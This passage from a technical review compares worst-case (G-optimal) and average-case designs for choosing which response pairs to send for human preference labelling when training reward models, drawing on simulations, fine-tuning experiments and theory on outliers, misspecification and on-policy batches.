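Guarding against every θ therefore gives the rare direction fewer labels than the 75/25 split does. Worst-case regret grows with the standard deviation and average regret with the variance, so when we average over prompts, a very uncertain direction counts for less under the worst-case criterion. The protection for rare prompts comes from taking the maximum over prompts. But the difference between 75/25 and 81/19 is small, and each split is within 3% of the optimum on the other's criterion.

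### Expected information gain

One average-case criterion chooses exactly the same designs as the worst-case one. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) proposed judging experiments by how much we expect to learn from them when the aim is to gain knowledge rather than make a decision. The measure is the expected divergence between our beliefs about θ after the experiment and our beliefs before it.

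With linear rewards, Gaussian noise and a normal prior, the posterior is also normal, and its spread doesn't depend on the labels. If the prior covariance is σ²R⁻¹, the expected gain from T labels is

½ log det(T V(π) + R) − ½ log det R

Chaloner and Verdinelli explain that the design affects only the first term. When the prior is vague or the budget is large, R becomes negligible, so maximising the gain means maximising det V(π), which is D-optimality. By the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, this design is also G-optimal. Someone who wants to learn as much as possible about θ on average will therefore choose the same pairs as someone who wants to limit the largest variance factor. This agreement is more surprising because, as Chaloner and Verdinelli note, G-optimality doesn't correspond to maximising any expected utility.

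An informative prior acts like labels that the developer already has. *cvxoptdes* (2026), which describes software for computing designs, treats the problem the same way, as D-optimally extending an existing design. If prior knowledge of the rare direction is worth 100 labels and the budget is 1,000, the best split in the running example is 55/45. With a budget of 100,000 labels, the best split is within a tenth of a percentage point of 50/50.

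Information gain and average regret are different averages. Information gain depends on the logarithm of the determinant, so halving the variance in the rare direction adds as much information as halving it in the common one, however often each type of prompt occurs. The 50/50 split gains about 0.2 bits more information than 75/25, but its average regret is 25% higher. A developer who already knows the mix of prompts and chooses the 50/50 split accepts that extra regret in exchange for information that will seldom matter.

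For preference votes, the equivalence is only approximate, because the posterior is not normal and a vote's information depends on θ. *Reviving The Classics* obtains a Bayesian D-optimal criterion by approximating the posterior with a normal distribution around the current estimate. Chaloner and Verdinelli note that in such nonlinear models the usual designs correspond to a prior concentrated on a single parameter value rather than a vague prior. So a design that leaves out the vote's information factor is D-optimal for a designer who is certain that θ is zero and every pair is a tie.

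## Which designs did better in experiments?

Designs usually outperformed random selection in simulations. In the one study that directly compared a worst-case design with an average-case design, the average-case design did better. But most of these experiments used simulated labels, and nearly all scored designs by an average, so they are weak evidence about worst-case guarantees.

### Dope with simulated rankings

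Mukherjee and colleagues tested Dope, their D-optimal design for rankings, on random vectors and on questions from two public datasets, Nectar and one from Anthropic. Each question has answers from several language models in Nectar and two answers in Anthropic's dataset. The researchers embedded the questions and answers in 768 dimensions, then used random projection to reduce the embeddings to 10 dimensions for Nectar and 6 for Anthropic's dataset. They multiplied every coordinate of the question by every coordinate of the answer, which gave 100 and 36 features, respectively.

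For each dataset, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a single θ to the recorded preferences and drew new rankings from the Plackett-Luce model with that θ, so nobody had to label anything for these tests. They scored each method by its ranking loss, the average number of wrongly ordered pairs of answers per question. The table shows how many rankings Dope needed to match the lowest loss of its closest competitor.

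| Pool | Answers per question | Features | Closest competitor | Dope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 random questions | 4 | 36 | 100 | 60 |
| 2,000 questions from Nectar | 5 | 100 | 500 | 150 |
| 2,000 questions from Anthropic's dataset | 2 | 36 | 1,000 | 300 |

Uniform sampling was among the closest competitors in the first and last rows. On Nectar, the closest competitor was APO, which greedily reduces the largest error over pairs. A threefold reduction in labels is large, but these problems are small. Dope used 300 labels on Anthropic's dataset, or about eight per feature. At the same ratio, an embedding with 4,096 features would need about 34,000 labels.

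### The trace design against Dope

Han and colleagues compared their trace-optimal design with Dope on synthetic data with 12 features, 200 prompts and 16 responses per prompt. The labels again came from a Bradley-Terry model. They measured the loss in the penalised objective, averaged over prompts. The trace design had the lowest mean loss at every budget tested, between 4% and 44% below Dope's. Since this loss is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, Dope would need about 80% more labels to close a 44% gap and about 4% more to close a 4% gap. The trace design's loss was also 58–61% below that of ActiveDPO, which normally picks new pairs as the model learns but here had to choose them all in one batch.

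The trace design therefore did best on the quantity it is built to minimise. The comparison covers mean losses over five random problems, with 20 repetitions each. It does not cover the worst prompt or the least favourable reward parameter, where a worst-case design should have its best chance of outperforming the trace design.

In other simulations, Han and colleagues found that a design computed at the initial model's parameter did almost as well as one computed at the true parameter. The worst method drew pairs according to the initial model's own probabilities, and in the simplest setting it hardly improved with more labels. That method is close to the common practice of sampling two responses from the initial model and sending them to annotators. But the initial models in these simulations strongly favoured a few responses, so the practice may do less harm when a model's responses are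 more varied.

### Fine-tuning language models

Han and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2-large to write film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. In one test, the design picked 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two responses. In another, it picked two of eight responses for each of 175 prompts. The baseline took the first 175 prompts in the first test and the first two responses in the second, which amounts to random selection because each run drew a new pool. Over 30 runs of the first test and 80 of the second, training on the design's pairs gave a better trade-off between reward and distance from the initial model than training on the baseline's.

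A G-optimal design could not have improved on random selection in the first test. GPT-2-large has 1,280 features, and 1,000 difference vectors in that many dimensions are normally linearly independent, so the design would weight every pair equally. The trace criterion still distinguishes between pairs because, ignoring a small regularisation term, it favours prompts on which the initial model is evenly split between the two responses.

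In a larger test, Han and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on human preferences from Anthropic's dataset. Using 128 features, the design selected 50% or 60% of the 160,800 labelled pairs, while the baseline took the same number from the start of the pool. GPT-4.1 then judged the trained models' responses to 500 test prompts against the responses annotators had preferred. The design's pairs led to higher win rates than the baseline's at both sample sizes and all three sampling temperatures.

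The human labels make this experiment more realistic, but it is not a strong test of design. Half of the pool cannot contain more information than the whole pool, so even perfect selection can help no more than doubling the number of labels would. The first pairs in a dataset may also differ from the rest in topic or origin, so a random half would have been a better baseline. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points.

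### Methods that learn between batches

*Reviving The Classics* compared eight rules for selecting pairs to train reward models. Three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters wrote responses to prompts from Anthropic's dataset, and an existing reward model labeled the pairs in place of human annotators. In each round, a rule selected between 125 and 1,000 pairs, and the researchers retrained the whole reward model. The rule that combined D-optimality with predicted vote shares did best. Reward models trained on its pairs ranked responses more accurately and found better responses among 500 candidates, and their results varied less over five random seeds. Comparing responses to different prompts usually made labels more useful, whichever rule selected the pairs.

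D-optimality without the vote shares, which is close to what Dope uses, was one of the weaker rules. This seems to contradict the earlier result that tuning Dope to an estimate of θ brought no clear benefit. One likely reason is that Dope's tuned versions had to estimate θ from a budget of at most 400 labels, whereas the reward models were retrained repeatedly on a growing dataset.

Prompt routing sends each prompt to the language model likely to answer it best. Here too, developers have to decide what feedback to collect, in this case which models people should compare on which prompts. The method in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) starts with uniform sampling, then shifts comparisons towards pairs of models with more uncertain results. In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, this method had much lower regret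 than uniform sampling when used with the paper's own estimator. The gain was often smaller with a standard Bradley-Terry fit, and three existing adaptive rules sometimes did worse than uniform sampling.

One simulation violates the Bradley-Terry assumption. For some prompts, most people prefer model 2 to model 1, model 1 to model 3, and model 3 to model 2, so no set of rewards can reproduce the votes. Many procedures ended with similar regret in this setting, although adaptive sampling still did better than uniform sampling when both used the same estimator.

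Roy and colleagues then replayed logged comparisons from three datasets and measured how often the learned ranking agreed with the recorded vote. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, adaptive sampling came close to 80% agreement after 100 comparisons, while uniform sampling did only slightly better than guessing. Adaptive sampling also had a substantial advantage on Chatbot Arena, which has about 33,000 votes from the public. On the newer LMArena-140K data, restricted to five strong models, both methods were still near chance after 300 comparisons.

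The last result may be less of a failure than it seems, because agreement with votes can be poor even when regret is close to zero. When two models are tied on a prompt, the votes split evenly and no method can predict them better than chance, but choosing either model adds no regret.

### When random selection did as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from active selection. They fine-tuned four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, using online DPO, in which the current model generates new responses throughout training. The active method first picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs of responses with the largest predicted difference in reward. Reward models or GPT-5 models supplied the labels and measured how often the trained model beat its starting version.

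In the harmlessness tests judged by a strong reward model, the win rates of active and random selection differed by at most 4.4 percentage points, and neither method was consistently ahead. With GPT-5-mini as judge, random selection won for all three models tested, by 3 to 19 points. Active selection took 181 seconds per cycle, and random selection took 9.

These results are stronger evidence against one active method than against optimal design. That method favoured pairs with a large difference in reward. Votes on such pairs are predictable, so they carry little information about θ. D-optimal selection also beat a rule that favoured large differences in *Reviving The Classics*. The extra time matters less for an offline design, which a developer computes once.

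Active selection did prevent some severe drops in accuracy. When Gemma-2B trained on labels from a weak reward model, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 12.4 points under random selection and 0.4 points under active selection. The three random-selection runs differed widely from their average, because some collapsed and others did not. A developer who cares about the worst run might therefore prefer active selection even if the average win rate stays the same, though three runs are too few to estimate how often runs collapse.

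A model can also have a high win rate after its output has collapsed. In one example from Oh and colleagues, Gemma-2B produced only empty responses after 500 training steps, yet the reward model that had supplied its labels still rated its output above the starting model's more than 70% of the time.

### How the score changes the winner

The earlier comparison of Dope with designs tuned to an estimate of θ is a rare case in which the same experiment has both a worst-case score and an average one. Mukherjee and colleagues report both after 500 labels:

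| Design | Largest prediction error | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dope, which ignores θ | 15.8 | 0.107 |
| Tuned to an estimate of θ after 400 labels | 19.8 | 0.104 |
| Tuned after 300 labels | 30.5 | 0.103 |
| Tuned after 100 labels | 100.4 | 0.142 |
| Tuned to the true θ | 9.2 | 0.092 |

Among the designs a developer could use, Dope has the lowest maximum error, while the design tuned after 300 labels has the lowest ranking loss. The difference in ranking loss is small enough to be due to chance, but the tuned design's maximum error is nearly twice Dope's, which readers could not see from ranking loss alone.

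The running example shows the same effect without sampling noise. The calculation uses 10,000 votes and a normal prior with standard deviation 0.4 on both reward gaps, as in the earlier comparison of average regrets. Random selection, which labels every prompt equally often and so splits the votes 90/10, misorders about 2.0% of pairs. The G-optimal design, which splits them 50/50, misorders about 2.2%. Random selection is therefore slightly better by ranking loss, but its worst-case regret on rare prompts is more than twice as high, at 10.7 thousandths instead of 4.8.

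On average squared error, by contrast, a G-optimal design can only beat or tie uniform random sampling. The average variance factor over the pool is exactly d under uniform sampling, and a G-optimal design keeps every variance factor at or below d. Beating random sampling on this score therefore doesn't show that the design protects the worst prompt.

Simulating a single reward parameter causes a further problem. The table shows the regret in the running example with 1,000 votes, in thousandths and averaged over prompts:

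| True reward parameter | 90/10 | 75/25 | 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) | 0.24 | 0.55 | 2.3 |
| (0, 0.2) | 3.2 | 1.1 | 0.25 |

Random selection would look about nine times better than the G-optimal design in an experiment that simulated only the first parameter, but the G-optimal design would look about 13 times better if only the second were simulated. A parameter θ fitted to a real dataset, as in the tests of Dope, is more plausible, but it is still only one parameter in the class.

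*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* argues that the worst case is a poor measure because maximal regret depends only on the hardest prompt and ignores mistakes below first place. A reward model that ranks the best of three responses first but reverses the other two has zero regret. Such mistakes matter for reinforcement learning, which uses the scores of many responses, but not for the plug-in rule. The paper instead aims to order every pair correctly, but this goal counts a mistake between two nearly equal responses as much as one between responses of very different quality.

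### An experiment that would compare the two criteria

A fair comparison would use the same pool, features, label budget and estimator for the G-optimal design, the trace design and random selection, and would choose responses by the plug-in rule in each case. It would report regret four ways, taking either the maximum or the average over reward parameters and either the maximum or the average over prompts.

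Finding the maximum over reward parameters takes a separate search for each design, because the least favourable gap depends on the design's accuracy. With two responses per prompt, a good starting point for the search is a gap of about 0.75 standard deviations on the prompt with the largest variance factor. For each parameter, the experimenter would simulate many sets of labels and average the regret on each prompt before taking any maximum. At the least favourable gap, the plug-in rule is wrong 23% of the time, and simulating 10,000 datasets would estimate this rate to within about 0.4 percentage points.

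Simulation is the right tool for measuring maximal regret, which is defined over an assumed class of parameters. Testing whether the assumptions hold requires human votes. One could collect 100 votes on each of 200 pairs, which would give every vote share a standard error of at most five percentage points. Each design could then draw its labels from these stored votes, so that all designs are compared using the same annotators. Collecting votes under different instructions, such as judging helpfulness and then harmlessness, would provide several real sets of preferences. A design's largest regret across these sets would be a lower bound on its regret under the least favourable preferences.

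The experiments in *Reviving The Classics* could provide part of the answer. They use 2,000 test prompts with 500 scored responses each, and the reported best-of-500 score is the reward of the plug-in choice, averaged over prompts. For each prompt, one could instead subtract the plug-in choice's reward from the best available reward. Averaging these differences over many more than five seeds would show which prompts each selection rule does worst on.

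## Where does a design built for the worst case fail?

The worst-case guarantee covers every reward parameter in the class, but it holds only if the reward is linear in the features and the pool contains the responses that matter. Even then, a design fixed in advance can waste labels on comparisons that the first few votes would have settled. These practical problems are separate from the philosophical objections to minimax regret, and most have at least a partial remedy.

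### One strange response can take half the budget

Suppose a pool has the difference vectors (1,0), (0,1) and (0,10). A label on (0,10) gives up to 100 times as much information about the second coordinate of θ as a label on (0,1). The G-optimal design therefore assigns half of the labels to (1,0), half to (0,10) and none to (0,1). The variance factor is 2 for (1,0) and (0,10), and 0.02 for (0,1).

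This is the right choice if the reward is linear. But a response that lies far from all the others may be defective, such as a page of garbled text. Annotators then reject it because it is nonsense, but in the reward model only the second feature can account for their votes. Suppose the true second coordinate is 0.2, so annotators slightly prefer ordinary responses with more of that feature. The garbled response has ten units more of it than its rival, and 99% of annotators reject it. The fitted reward difference is about −4.6, and dividing by ten gives a second coordinate of about −0.46. The plug-in rule then picks the worse response on every ordinary prompt of type (0,1), and collecting more labels reduces the estimated uncertainty without correcting the error.

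Random selection doesn't solve this. If we add one such prompt to the 100 in the running example and label every prompt equally often, the estimate is still about −0.21. Assuming that features have length at most one doesn't help either, because dividing all the features by ten leaves the design unchanged.

The designer can look for outliers before computing the design. *TuneAhead* (2026) flags texts whose embeddings lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, and notes that such texts are often mislabelled, noisy or from a different domain. Applied to the lengths of difference vectors, this rule would catch up to 11 pairs of length 10 alongside 100 pairs of length one. With 12 or more it would catch none, because the outliers inflate the standard deviation. A cut-off based on the median length avoids this problem. No such rule can distinguish nonsense from a rare but legitimate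 request, which a worst-case design should protect, so someone should read the longest pairs before discarding them.

A more robust fitting method is not enough. *Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models* (2026) notes that M-estimates, which can give surprising measurements less weight, protect against outlying measurements but not necessarily against outlying features. In the example, the votes on the garbled response are nearly unanimous, so none looks surprising. The paper sets this problem aside because experimenters choose their own design points, but that reason is weaker when the points come from raw model output.

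Long vectors can also result from how the designer builds the features. *Beyond Prompt Count* (2026) describes a D-optimal rule for selecting training prompts that multiplies each prompt's vector by the square root of the total length of its responses. A prompt with four times as much text therefore counts four times as much in the information matrix. The paper's cost-aware version divides each prompt's gain by its relative length. For comparisons, a designer could instead cap the length of the difference vectors, but scaling them all to length one would make two nearly identical responses look as informative as two very different ones.

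Outliers can also come in groups. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested active learning on questions about images, with five models and four datasets. A wide variety of methods failed to beat random selection. They tended to select groups of questions that the models could not learn to answer, such as those that require outside knowledge or reading text in the image. Removing these questions from the pool made active learning considerably more efficient. *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023) also found poor results for every active method it tried, and examined whether hard-to-learn examples were the reason. When it removed those examples, the accuracy of random selection changed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each test set, which suggests that they had contributed little.

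### When the reward is not linear in the features

The garbled response is an extreme case of a general problem. If the features leave out something that annotators care about, no θ describes the true rewards exactly. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) studies rewards within ε of a linear function. The learner can query the rewards of single options, which makes the effect easier to see than with votes.

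Even without noise, least squares combines the departures from linearity at the options it has seen. For an option with features b, these departures can shift the estimate by at most

ε · Σ π(a) |bᵀ V⁻¹ a| ≤ ε √(bᵀ V⁻¹ b)

The variance factor therefore limits this error as well as the noise, and a G-optimal design minimises the largest value of the bound. In the running example with the extra pair (0.6, 0.6), suppose the observed differences for (1,0) and (0,1) are both too high by ε. The estimate for the extra pair is then too high by 1.2ε, which is exactly ε times the square root of 1.44, the pair's variance factor.

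With many features, small departures from the linear model can add up to a large regret. Lattimore and colleagues use a design with few options whose largest variance factor is at most 2d, where d is the number of features. They show that the plug-in choice, the option with the highest estimated reward, is within 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best option, where ε is the linear model's largest error. For 768 features, this bound is about 80ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the linear model is off by 0.01, the guarantee allows a regret of about 0.8, no matter how many labels the developer buys.

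For some sets of features, no method can do much better with a reasonable number of queries. With 768 features, getting within 80ε takes about 5,800 well-chosen queries, but getting within 2ε can take at least 13 billion. The hard case requires an enormous number of options whose features are almost at right angles to each other, so real pools may be much easier.

The departures increase the average error less. When the learner samples options at random and we average the squared error over the same distribution, they add only a term of order ε², without the factor of d. But the plug-in rule can still pick one of the few badly misjudged options, as in the earlier example with 1,000 responses.

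Misspecification also changes which design is best. Wiens (2025), in *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, splits the average squared prediction error into variance from noise and bias from the wrong model. A uniform design, which measures every point equally often, minimises the largest possible bias. The design that minimises the average variance is usually called I-optimal and corresponds to the V-optimal design described earlier.

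One example fits a straight line to 40 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1. The I-optimal design, which is also G-optimal here, puts half of the measurements at each end. This makes sense if the relationship is a straight line, but measurements at the ends can't reveal a bend in the middle. The uniform design has 48% more average variance, but its maximum squared bias is only a twentieth as large. Its bias is smaller because least squares with equal weights finds the best straight line for the whole set of points, leaving only the bias that no straight line could remove.

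A designer who mainly worries that the features are wrong therefore has a worst-case argument for random selection. The argument assumes a limit on the total squared departure from linearity, and it covers only the error averaged over the pool, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the error on the worst prompt.

Wiens proves that minimising a weighted sum of variance and maximum bias gives the lowest variance for a given limit on the bias. A simpler compromise is to assign 80% of the labels to the G-optimal design and 20% to random pairs. This raises the largest variance factor by at most 25%, and in the running example it gives a split of 58/42. The random pairs also help test the reward model's features, which are probably wrong if the model predicts votes well on the designed pairs but poorly on the random ones.

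### Rules that the criterion cannot rank

Once the labels are in, the developer still has to decide how to use them. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare rules that choose the option with the highest value of

average observed reward + α/√n

where n is the number of observations of that option. A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, which avoids options with little data. Zero gives the plug-in rule, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule, which favours options with little data. All of these rules have the best possible maximal regret up to a logarithmic factor, as long as α is not too large in either direction. The worst case depends mainly on the option with the fewest observations, and every rule can misjudge that one.

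The rules behave very differently in particular cases. Suppose one response has 10,000 ratings and another has 100, the rating noise has a standard deviation of one, and the true rewards differ by 0.1. The table shows regrets in thousandths for α = −1.5, 0 and 1.5.

| Rule | Regret if the response with 10,000 ratings is better | Regret if the response with 100 ratings is better | Largest regret relative to difficulty |
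|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 1 | 64 | 0.8 |
| Plug-in | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| Optimistic | 64 | 1 | 8 |

Part of the problem is that the theorem ignores constants. The exact maximal regret over all possible gaps is about 0.017 for the plug-in rule and 0.068 for the other two, so the plug-in rule is the best of the three here by exact minimax regret. But someone might reasonably prefer pessimism for reasons that this criterion cannot capture.

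Comparing each rule with the best possible result in every case doesn't work either. Xiao and colleagues show that no rule can always stay within a constant factor of that result. A rule that leans towards one option does extremely well when that option is better, and a neutral rule cannot match that performance for both options.

They therefore propose dividing the regret in each case by a measure of difficulty. This is the smallest expected error a good estimator would make in estimating the best option's reward if it were told which option is best. The criterion is therefore more lenient when there is little data on the best option. By this criterion, pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, whereas the relative regret of the other two rules can be arbitrarily worse. The last column of the table illustrates this, using the expected error of the average rating as the difficulty.

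The weighting favours pessimism almost by construction, because a pessimistic rule's regret is at most twice the margin of error for the best option. It is sensible for a developer who would accept missing a good untested response but not a good one with thousands of ratings. A designer can also make the choice of rule matter less by collecting the same number of ratings for each response. If both had 5,050, all three rules would always pick the same one.

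### Labels on comparisons that are already settled

A G-optimal design keeps reducing the uncertainty about a pair even when it is already obvious which response is better. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun argue that the location of a confidence interval matters as well as its width. If the interval for a reward difference runs from 1 to 3, the better response is clear. An interval from −0.05 to 0.15 is ten times narrower, but it contains zero, so either response could be better.

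Their ideal design minimises the largest ratio of a pair's standard deviation to its reward gap. If the gap is 1 in the common direction and 0.1 in the rare one, about 1% of the labels go to the common direction and 99% to the rare one.

Stopping labelling on pairs that are already settled can save many labels. Suppose there are d pairs at right angles to each other, all with a gap of 1 except for one near-tie with a gap of ε. A method based on G-optimality labels all the pairs about equally often until it has settled the near-tie, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. A method that stops labelling settled pairs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². For 768 pairs and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 76,800 and 868. Both counts assume the goal is to order every pair correctly, and a developer who cares about regret can stop earlier.

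Nobody knows the gaps in advance, so Zhao and Jun start with a batch chosen by G-optimal design. They then repeatedly estimate the gaps, drop the pairs that are clearly settled and compute a new design for the rest. At the end, annotators relabel every pair selected after the first batch, because the proof requires a final dataset whose pairs don't depend on its own labels. This roughly doubles the number of labels those rounds need.

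A simpler version picks the pair for which the margin of error minus the estimated gap is largest. On Anthropic's preference data, with batches of 50 pairs and 50 repetitions, it predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five other methods. D-optimal selection did well early but improved little later. Picking the pair with the smallest estimated gap started slowly but caught up.

That last method can also fail badly. In a simulation with 100 pairs, 40 were near-ties that pointed in the same direction except for their small reward gaps. The method used most of its labels on these and left the estimates for many easy pairs too uncertain to certify. Starting with a worst-case design protects against this.

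There is also evidence against favouring near-ties at all. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that two methods designed for bandits with pairwise comparisons did worse than random sampling when used to build preference datasets. They found good responses, but the resulting pairs were too similar in quality. Methods that chose pairs with large differences in quality did better, which the paper attributes to less noisy labels. This conflicts with the experiments in which favouring large differences gave little or no benefit. The linear theory cannot resolve this conflict, because training a whole language model also changes its features.

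### When good responses are missing from the pool

A design can only choose among the responses in the pool, and these usually come from the model the developer wants to improve. Suppose this model produces an excellent type of response 1% of the time. If the developer samples two responses per prompt, only about 2% of pairs compare the excellent type with something else. With a larger pool, a designer could assign half of the labels to such pairs. But if the model produces an excellent response of this type only once in a million samples, the pool will probably not contain one.

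In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim and colleagues measure this problem with a coverage number C, which is large when the ideal model's responses vary in directions that the starting model rarely samples. They prove that any method that learns only from pairs sampled from the starting model can need on the order of C/ε² labels to estimate the parameter to within ε. In the worst case, C grows exponentially with the distance between the two models' parameters.

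On-policy training samples each new batch from the latest model. If the first batch is large enough to move the model in the right direction, the second contains more of the relevant responses, and the process repeats with later batches. On-policy training then needs roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε) labels, where R is the upper limit on the size of the parameter. With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 100,000 labels for sampling from the starting model and about 4,000 for on-policy training, ignoring constants.

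Kim and colleagues also show that a design made in advance can remove the dependence on C. For each prompt, they first find the distribution over responses that minimises the largest variance factor, measuring features relative to the prompt's average. They then choose how often to use each prompt. They collect data in two rounds, each time drawing half of the pairs from this "preferential G-optimal design" and half from the current model. The designed half guarantees that the first round covers every direction, and the second round adds accuracy where the improved model's responses vary.

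This design is hard to use with a language model because it needs a list of all possible responses and a separate calculation for every prompt. Its largest variance factor is only guaranteed to be at most d², compared with d for an ordinary G-optimal design, and it is an open question whether this guarantee can be improved. The theorem also requires ε to be at most of order 1/d, which means hundreds of millions of labels for 768 features and R = 1.

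Their experiments support on-policy sampling but did not test the new design. On a summarisation task, a model trained for five on-policy rounds kept improving, while one trained five times on the first batch stopped improving early and then got worse. However, the on-policy model received five times as many labels, all from a reward model. In a general chat experiment, a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 32.0% to 41.3% with one batch and to 45.4% with three on-policy batches. The first batch gave about 70% of the improvement.

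### Why a few batches may be enough

Waiting for each vote before choosing the next comparison is impractical, but pausing once or twice to use the votes collected so far may be feasible, especially if the data arrives weekly anyway. The first batch can follow a worst-case design, because nobody yet knows which comparisons are near-ties. The next batch can concentrate on the near-ties and include responses from the partly trained model.

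The running example shows how much a single pause can help. Suppose the reward gap is 1 on common prompts and 0.1 on rare ones, and the budget is 1,000 votes:

| Plan | Votes on common prompts | Votes on rare prompts | Regret on each rare prompt, in thousandths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One G-optimal batch | 500 | 500 | 13.2 |
| G-optimal batch of 400, then 600 on the near-tie | 200 | 800 | 7.9 |
| All votes on the near-tie | 0 | 1,000 | 5.7 |

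After the first 400 votes, the common gap is about six standard deviations from zero, so the developer can safely stop labelling common prompts. The two-batch plan achieves about 70% of the reduction in regret possible if the developer knew from the start which direction was close.

The greedy method of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also works in batches. It updates its estimate only between batches, so annotators can label all the comparisons in a batch in parallel.

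Batches cannot fix every kind of poor coverage. If prompts keep arriving in an arbitrary order, a feature that first appears on the last prompt will still be missing from all the earlier data, as in the impossibility theorem for ODPO. Tasks with many steps are also difficult because reaching an informative situation may require a particular sequence of actions. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that a data-collection policy fixed in advance can then need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of steps. With four actions per step, ten steps and enough different states, the bound contains a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. Starting from a nearly optimal policy doesn't remove this exponential growth, so a simple two-phase plan can fail too. But the paper describes passive and active collection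 as similarly effective in bandit problems, where each choice ends the episode. Comparing complete responses to a fixed set of prompts is closer to this easier case.
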